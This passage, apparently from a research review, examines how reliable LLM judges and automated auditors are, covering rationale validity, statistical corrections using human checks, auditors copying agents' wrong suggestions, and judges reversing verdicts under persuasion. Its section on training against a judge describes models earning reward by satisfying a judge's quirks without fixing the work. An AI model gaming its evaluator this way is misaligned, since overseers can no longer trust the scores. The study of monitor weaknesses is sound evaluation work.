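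The researchers also used GPT-4o to score the same 120 rationales, to check whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the two Claude judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't favour them. It accepted 50% of their 26 rationales, while GPT-4o accepted 69% and the person accepted 73%.

### Combining the measures

Separate scores don't show how many verdicts pass all three tests. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers and gives the correct verdict on 900. For 630 of those 900, its rationale names the real flaw. For 800 of them, it is also right on every changed version of the pair. The number of pairs that pass all three tests could be anywhere from 530 to 630, depending on how much those two groups overlap.

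Multiplying 63% by 80% gives 504, which is impossible. Both groups lie within the 900 correct verdicts, and only 100 of those verdicts fail on a changed version. Even if all 100 had good rationales, 530 of the 630 would remain. At the other extreme, all 630 could hold up under every change. In general, if *C* verdicts are correct, *S* of them have supporting rationales and *T* of them stay correct under every change, the number *J* that passes everything satisfies:

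*S* + *T* − *C* ≤ *J* ≤ the smaller of *S* and *T*

If the two properties were unrelated among correct verdicts, *J* would be 630 × 800/900, or 560. But they may well be related, and the totals don't show how. These two invented judges have the same totals:

| Correct verdicts | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Good rationale, correct under every change | 530 | 630 |
| Good rationale, wrong after some change | 100 | 0 |
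| Bad rationale, correct under every change | 270 | 170 |
| Bad rationale, wrong after some change | 0 | 100 |

For Judge B, every verdict that fails after a change had a bad rationale, so the changes help to find unsupported verdicts. For Judge A, only verdicts with good rationales fail. All 270 of its unsupported verdicts survive every change, perhaps because it relies on a habit that none of the changes disturbs. The totals alone don't distinguish the two judges, so researchers need to keep the results for each item.

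The 800 must also count strict consistency, meaning only verdicts that are right in both orders. If it included every unchanged verdict, right or wrong, up to 100 of them could be wrong, and the lower limit would fall from 530 to 430. The two counts can differ widely. On the full set in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, GPT-4o-mini chose the same answer in both orders 80.9% of the time but was right both times only 61.0% of the time.

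The measures can also move in opposite directions in real judges. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested judges that check medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria. When gpt-oss-20b gave ratings from 0 to 10 instead of "true" or "false", its accuracy fell in all four settings. Across the two judges tested, ratings made verdicts more stable in seven of eight settings, but they also made the written critique less likely to support the verdict in seven of eight.

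The judge's critiques supported its verdict more often when it gave the verdict first, as might be expected if it was justifying a decision it had already made. The accuracy figures are less certain because the reference labels came from a majority vote of three other models.

### A weak judge or hard items?

A judge's score also depends on the difficulty of the items. *Item response theory*, which test designers use to compare people who answered different questions, estimates ability and difficulty separately. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a judge of ability θ is right on an item of difficulty *b* with probability:

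*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

Suppose one judge has an ability of 1 and gets items of difficulty −1, while another has an ability of 2 and gets items of difficulty 1.5. The first will be right 88% of the time and the second 62%, even though the second would be right 95% of the time on the first judge's items. Researchers can tell from the results that the second judge is better only if both judges have answered some of the same items. RankJudge's ratings of judges and conversations use an equivalent formula.

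Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied a related model to seven judges that rate summaries, chatbot replies and images. Here the quality of the rated item takes the place of a student's ability, and different wordings of the judge's prompt take the place of exam questions. Each judge used the original prompt and three slightly altered ones, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. The probability that prompt *p* gives item *j* a score of at least *k* is:

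*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−α_p(θ_j − β_pk))

Here θ_j is the quality of item *j* as the judge perceives it, β_pk is the quality an item needs to score *k* under prompt *p*, and α_p is how sharply that prompt separates good items from bad ones. If an item's score changes with the wording but its estimated quality stays the same, the prompt accounts for the change in this model.

Choi and colleagues then calculated a reliability from these estimates:

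ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty)

The study also measured how much the spread of quality within each score varied between prompts. No judge met the thresholds for both measures on every criterion. Image judges were highly reliable (0.80 to 0.96) but very sensitive to wording, and their scores barely correlated with human ratings. These judges seem to have precisely measured something other than the quality people had in mind.

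Choi and colleagues interpret a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that reliability also depends on how much the items differ. For example, if the variance of quality is 4 and the judge's average uncertainty is 1, the reliability is 0.8. If the same judge rates a more uniform set with a variance of 1 and its uncertainty is unchanged, the reliability falls to 0.5.

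Zhu used an older statistic, KR-20, to demonstrate the problem. KR-20 measures whether the points on a checklist rank answers consistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-point checklists and misjudged 4.72% of the points. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free labels. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only the spread of the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A low KR-20 may therefore be due to the test set rather than the judge.

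Average agreement can also hide differences in which items are hard. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) modelled the ratings that people and 17 small open-weight judges gave to 1,600 news summaries. It accounted for each summary's quality, each rater's strictness and the criterion, then measured how far the actual ratings were from the predicted ones.

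Estimates of quality from experts and the larger judges had a rank correlation of 0.69, but these deviations had a correlation of only 0.09. Across all raters, the language models' ratings were especially hard to predict when the models checked whether a summary agreed with its source, while people's ratings were harder to predict for coherence.

These models use only scores, so they can't show whether a judge reasoned validly. Researchers could instead fit the same kind of model to whether the judge passed all three tests on each item, much as RankJudge gave credit only when the judge also located and named the flaw. This would show whether a low joint score came from a weak judge or a hard set of items.

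### What to report

Suppose the judge in the 1,000-pair example passed all three tests on 560 pairs. Each flawed answer has five lines, the judge has to name the faulty one, and each pair has three changed versions. The main results would look like this:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original | 90% | 88–92% | 50% |
| Correct, with the real flaw named | 63% | 60–66% | 10% |
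| Correct on the original and all three changed versions | 80% | 77–82% | 6% |
| All of these | 56% | 53–59% | 1% |

The report should also publish the results for each item, so that readers can see which verdicts failed which test and recalculate the totals.

These intervals assume that the pairs are independent. If many pairs come from the same question, or a few questions cause most of the errors, the true uncertainty is larger. In Zhu's data, 5 of 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so Zhu calculated intervals by resampling whole questions. Changed versions of one pair should likewise be grouped rather than counted as separate items.

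Always giving the most common label is sometimes a better baseline than random guessing. Mikhailov and colleagues found that this would match human preferences 66.0% of the time, because people declared so many ties. Only one of their 12 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more accurate, at 68.8%. On a measure that gives each label equal weight, nine of the 12 beat this baseline.

A report also needs to state how often the scorer accepts invalid rationales and how often it rejects valid ones. These rates should come from people who haven't seen the scorer's decisions and who check enough of both its acceptances and its rejections. The formula given earlier can then be used with these rates to correct the share of rationales that the scorer accepts.

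The same formula doesn't work on the judge's accuracy when the labels are already known. If a judge has an accuracy of *a* on both labels, the formula gives (2*a* − 1)/(2*a* − 1), or 100%, however accurate the judge is. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* used the formula this way, and 30 of 35 corrected values came out above 100%. The paper attributes this to differences in difficulty between subsets, but the formula would fail even if the subsets were equally difficult.

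For the changed versions, readers need to know who checked that each change had its intended effect, how many versions failed the check, and how often verdicts changed when the judge was rerun on the same text. The check needs to cover the meaning of the text as well as its form. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, the automatic check on polished and padded answers covered their length but not their meaning.

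Results for each item can also help people decide which verdicts to review. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) estimated the risk that a panel of judges was wrong without using the correct labels. The estimate combined the panel's uncertainty, mismatches between judges and sensitivity to changes such as swapping the answers. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the majority vote was wrong on 23% of all items but only 6% of the half with the lowest estimated risk. A simpler measure of the panel's uncertainty did almost as well, with 8%.

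## If the labels are right, does an automated audit need valid reasons?

Some audits don't need valid reasons. A company that wants to know what share of its AI agents' sessions break a rule can calculate that share without the judge's rationales. Even the judge that reacts to missing pound signs could help to estimate how many solutions are wrong, if careless pupils tend both to leave out pound signs and to make mistakes.

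The labels don't have to be accurate either, as long as the company knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. It can measure this by having people check a sample of the labels.

### Counting failures with a judge that makes mistakes

Suppose human checks show that the judge flags 90% of sessions with a violation and 5% of those without. If 6% of sessions really contain a violation, the judge will flag:

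0.06 × 0.90 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 10.1%

That is far too high, but the correction that Lee and colleagues apply to judges recovers the true rate:

(10.1% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 6%

In the version of their paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Lee and colleagues show that this correction still works when failures become more or less common. If violations rise to 20% of sessions, the judge flags 22%, and the correction gives 20%. A different correction might reuse the share of flags that were real in the human sample (about 53%) and the small share of violations among unflagged sessions. It would give only 12%, because real violations now make up a larger share of the flags than they did in that sample.

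Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the researchers used 10% of the human votes to measure its errors. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

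Since the company has to pay for human labels anyway, it could instead use them to count failures directly. If the judge is right with probability *q* on both kinds of session, and θ is the true failure rate, the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate only when:

*q*(1 − *q*) / (2*q* − 1)² < θ(1 − θ)

This assumes a large human sample and unlimited judge labels. A judge with 85% accuracy never meets the condition. A judge with 90% accuracy meets it only if between 17% and 83% of sessions fail, and one with 95% accuracy only if between 6% and 94% fail. If 2% of sessions fail, the judge needs more than 98% accuracy. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

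### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the judge

The human labels can do both jobs, measuring the judge's errors and helping to estimate the failure rate. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, describe a method that works like this:

1. One or more judges score each new item.
2. A program uses those scores and earlier human labels to predict what a person would decide, and how uncertain that prediction is.
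3. It sets the probability of a human check, which is higher when the person's label is harder to predict but never falls below a fixed minimum.
4. A random draw decides whether a person checks the item.
5. The program updates its range for the true failure rate, and the audit can stop once the range is narrow enough.

A standard formula, on which the method builds, shows why a bad judge doesn't bias the result. Let *f* be the predicted label, *Y* the human label and π the probability of a check. *R* is 1 if the check happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each item contributes:

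*f* + (*R*/π)(*Y* − *f*)

Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the item is a failure (*Y* = 1), and the chance of a check is 1 in 4. A check gives 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4, and no check gives 0.2. The average is (3.4 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 1, which is the correct label. An absurd prediction would give the same average, but with more noise.

Gao and colleagues prove that their range has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average at every point in the audit, assuming that the human labels are correct and that all the items come from one unchanging population. The judges don't need to be unbiased, well calibrated or independent of each other.

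On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a range 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. With no judge, a simple random sample of about 385 human labels would give a 95% interval at most 10 points wide. The method needs more labels because it lets auditors watch the results and stop at any time. When Gao and colleagues fixed the sample size in advance in a simulation, about 500 human labels gave a range 7 points wide, compared with nearly 800 without judges.

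In the simulation, the common practice of sending people the items on which judges disagree did much worse than choosing items at random. Disagreement between judges was a poor indicator of which human labels were hard to predict.

An audit that only counts failures can ignore the judge's reasons, as long as people keep checking a random sample. But checking a sample only guarantees accuracy on average, so it doesn't show which individual verdicts are right or what to do about them.

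### Repairing what the audit finds

Suppose an audit correctly flags 400 defects but gives the wrong reason for 36% of them, about the rate Lu and colleagues found for software vulnerabilities. The count is still correct, but about 144 repairs start from the wrong diagnosis.

If a test reproduces the defect, a wrong repair will only waste time, because the test will still fail and the engineer will keep looking. Without such a test, the team may mark the defect as fixed. If tests expose three-quarters of the 144 wrong repairs, 36 defects will remain in the product but be recorded as fixed.

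The need for repairs can also change which judge is better. Suppose there are 500 defects:

| Judge | Defects flagged | Right reason given | Label accuracy on defects | Supported-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 256 | 80% | 51% |
| B | 340 | 306 | 68% | 61% |

Judge A finds more defects, but Judge B gives engineers 50 more correct starting points. A team with time to investigate every flag might still prefer Judge A.

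Bad feedback can make answers worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), systems revised their answers using feedback from a judge that wasn't shown the material the answers had to respect. On instruction following and question answering, the final answers were worse than the original ones, and on instruction following they got worse with each round. What the judges were shown mattered more than which of three judges gave the feedback, even though the judges' prices differed at least tenfold.

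Feedback can help a lot when it is based on better information. Zhang and colleagues had a judge compare an answer with a list of criteria, choose one to three kinds of improvement from a fixed list of eight, and then write advice. One revision raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Advice from Qwen3-30B-A3B always led to larger gains than advice from gpt-oss-20b.

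The study didn't measure whether the advice was valid, so it can't show that better reasons caused the larger gains. It also mainly compared the revised answers with the original ones, not with second attempts made without advice, so part of the improvement may have come from trying again.

### Moving to new kinds of cases

The correction by Lee and colleagues assumes the judge's error rates stay the same. If a school adopts a template that adds pound signs automatically, the judge that reacts to missing pound signs will flag nothing. With the old error rates, the formula gives (0% − 5%)/85%, which is negative, so the audit would report a failure rate of zero. Xu and Gao's fine-tuned judges failed in a similar way once the agent's reasoning no longer stopped at the error.

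Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. That helps only with differences someone has anticipated. Continuing to check the new items at random is safer, although a sudden change in the items also violates the assumption behind Gao and colleagues' guarantee.

Replacing the judge has the same effect as changing the items. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B but only 12% to 15% for several versions of MiniMax, a stronger model. A company that updates its judge therefore needs new human labels. Adding more judges is a poor substitute for those labels, because majority votes in the same study helped little when judges made the same mistakes.

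A judge whose verdict depends on the actual flaw should transfer better than one that relies on a habit. A valid rationale isn't enough to identify such a judge, because the rationale may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict. Reversal tests therefore give more direct evidence.

### Auditors that repeat an earlier suggestion

An auditor can also be accurate because someone else has already found the answer. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested this with a simulated supply chain of six AI agents, which handled steps from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. Each agent filed a report, and a separate auditor model read the reports and named the step where the defect had entered.

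When an agent raised an alarm, its report included a line naming the suspected step. Arslan deleted only this line and kept the agent's alarm and evidence. The table shows how often the auditor, Qwen3-30B, named the right step. A suggestion counts as correct if any agent proposed the true step.

| Agents | Agents' suggestion | With the suggestion | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
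| GPT-4.1 mini | Correct | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Correct | 80.6% | 71.6% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the auditor did much worse than random guessing among the five steps, which would be right 20% of the time. It could find many of these defects, since it was right 60% of the time on the GPT-4.1 mini cases when it read the original documents instead of the reports. But deleting the suggestion also made the auditor less accurate when the suggestion was correct, so the net effect depends on how reliable the agents are:

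Change in accuracy = *P*(wrong) × change when wrong + *P*(correct) × change when correct

For both sets of agents, deleting the suggestion helps overall if the agents are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. GPT-4.1 mini's suggestions were wrong in about 60% of these cases, so the formula gives a gain of about 19 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's were wrong in 27%, so the gain is less than one point. Arslan reports an overall gain of only 9.5 points for GPT-4.1 mini, apparently from a different set of cases.

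In a separate test, Arslan included runs with no defect, and the auditor mostly relayed the agents' views. It never accused anyone in the 7,996 of these runs where every agent had stayed silent. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor accused someone in 34% of runs with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 63% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

Arslan added the exploratory experiment of deleting the line after planning a study of how shared responsibility affects reporting. The original hypothesis failed, but the line's effect appeared again in later tests, including with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors. When the suggestion was wrong, removing it raised their accuracy by 8.5 to 39 points. In a second simulation, where different vendors handled building, testing and releasing software, removing wrong suggestions helped even more, and removing correct ones did no clear harm.

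Anyone who tested the auditor only with reliable agents could have mistaken its high accuracy for an ability to investigate. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* found that judges checking whether documents are current depend similarly on the record they are given. When that record had gaps, they missed faults they had caught from the texts alone. After a warning that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of these faults, but their false alarms also returned. The test used only 24 pairs of documents.

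### The court experiment

Models don't always repeat errors they are given. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models act as judge in 120 US Supreme Court cases. One side's argument misstated a procedural fact, usually what the lower court had decided, while the case record stated it correctly. The models adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%.

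Xie and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the models checked the record, because they may have remembered the cases. Repeating the experiment with invented cases would remove that possibility. With a basic prompt, only 9% of rulings explicitly corrected the error, and a prompt that described a judge's duties raised this to 25%. The other rulings either stated the true fact without mentioning the mistake or left the matter out.

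The court result is compatible with Arslan's because the models in the court experiment had the correct record, while Arslan's auditor had only the reports and some initial documents. Arslan's auditor did much better when it could read the full documentation.

The same models were less careful with other material. Xie and colleagues asked them to decide whether to accept research papers when three vague reviews opposed one specific review. With the basic prompt, the models followed the vague majority against the paper's real outcome 48% of the time. Models that saw only the paper disagreed with the real outcome 31% of the time, so the reviews probably account for about 17 percentage points. When the models summarised evidence given to a parliamentary committee, they left out both limitations the witness had stated for 47% of the claims they cited. That figure is uncertain because three human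 annotators' labels implied rates from 14% to 85%.

### When someone argues with the judge

An audit may allow the audited party to appeal. A judge with good reasons for its verdicts should be able to defend the correct ones on appeal and change the wrong ones.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine models as judges on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a response was harmful or whether AI had written a text. After each verdict, a script challenged the judge for ten turns, for example by claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed. In another test, a language model challenged the judge and adapted its arguments to the judge's replies.

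Changes that carried no new information, such as asking again, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts on average, depending on the judge. The claim about three reviewers changed 19% to 71%, depending on the task, and the adaptive persuaders changed 62% to 91%. On average, only about half the verdicts had changed by the tenth turn, so the 62% to 91% range probably includes every verdict that at least one of three persuaders changed.

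Where correct labels were available, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure and 70% of those under adaptive pressure moved away from the correct label, so the challenges usually made the judges less accurate. If a judge starts out right on 65% of items and changes its verdicts at random, 65% of the changes will be for the worse, so these figures don't necessarily mean that judges gave up correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones.

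The researchers chose borderline items, which made the judges look less stable under scripted pressure. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive persuaders were about as successful as on the borderline items. The study had no human comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that most judges in use today give one verdict and never face a challenge.

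*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found the same contrast. Only 2 of 200 verdicts changed when the judge repeated the evaluation, but 49% changed when someone argued for the opposite answer. Appeals to authority were the most effective, changing 74%. When the researchers chose which answer to argue for regardless of the judge's first verdict, appeals to authority changed only 32%. Repeating a question is therefore a poor test of whether a verdict will hold up when challenged, and *The Stability Trap* found that it is also a poor test of the reasons behind a verdict.

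### Training a model against the judge

When developers use a judge's verdicts as a reward, the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judge approves. If the judge penalizes missing pound signs, the model can earn a higher reward by adding them without fixing the arithmetic. Training then changes the judge's error rates, so a correction based on the original answers will overstate the improvement.

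Zhang and colleagues ran experiments related to whether a judge with better critiques trains better models. They trained two small models to answer medical and scientific questions, using the judge's verdicts as the reward. The trained models never saw the critiques. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the results.

Judges that gave the verdict before the critique produced the best results, or tied for them, in 12 of 16 comparisons. This order had also produced critiques that better supported the verdicts, but text written after the verdict can't have improved the reward. Asking for a critique may still have changed the verdicts, as it did when Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o to explain its code reviews.

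The results for ratings were the opposite. Giving ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts made gpt-oss-20b less accurate, but the models it trained with ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. Across both judges, ratings led to better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, despite the weaker link between critiques and verdicts.

The likely reason is that ratings produced fewer ties. The training method compares eight answers to the same question and uses the differences in their rewards to train the model. If all eight receive the same reward, they provide no training signal, however accurate the verdicts are. Many of the gains were small, though, and some were within the variation between runs.

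Critiques that better support their verdicts therefore don't reliably lead to better training. It is still unknown whether *valid* critiques do, because Zhang and colleagues measured only whether a critique supported its verdict, not whether the critique was true.

Judges can also be useful without giving any reasons. When they picked the best of several answers, the average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. If the judges had been choosing answers that only exploited their weaknesses, more candidates might have made the results worse. But the final grader was another language model, so it may have shared some of those weaknesses. It would be safer to have people regularly check the answers of the model being trained.

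### Which measure each use needs

The right measure depends on what people will do with the verdicts.

| Use of the audit | What to measure | Are valid reasons needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how many items fail | The judge's error rates, or the failure rate itself, using random human checks | No |
| Choosing the best of several answers | Accuracy on similar sets of answers, in different orders | No, if the choices hold up under human checks |
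| Repairing defects | Supported-correct rate, with false alarms reported separately | Yes, unless another process finds the cause |
| Judging new kinds of items, or using a new judge | Reversal tests and new human labels | The verdict has to depend on the flaw, even if the judge gives no rationale |
| Assigning blame or hearing appeals | Explanation recovery, and accuracy after wrong suggestions and unfounded challenges | Yes |
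| Training a model | Human checks of the trained model's answers, and reversal tests on them | The verdict has to depend on the flaw, and any critique used as feedback has to be valid |
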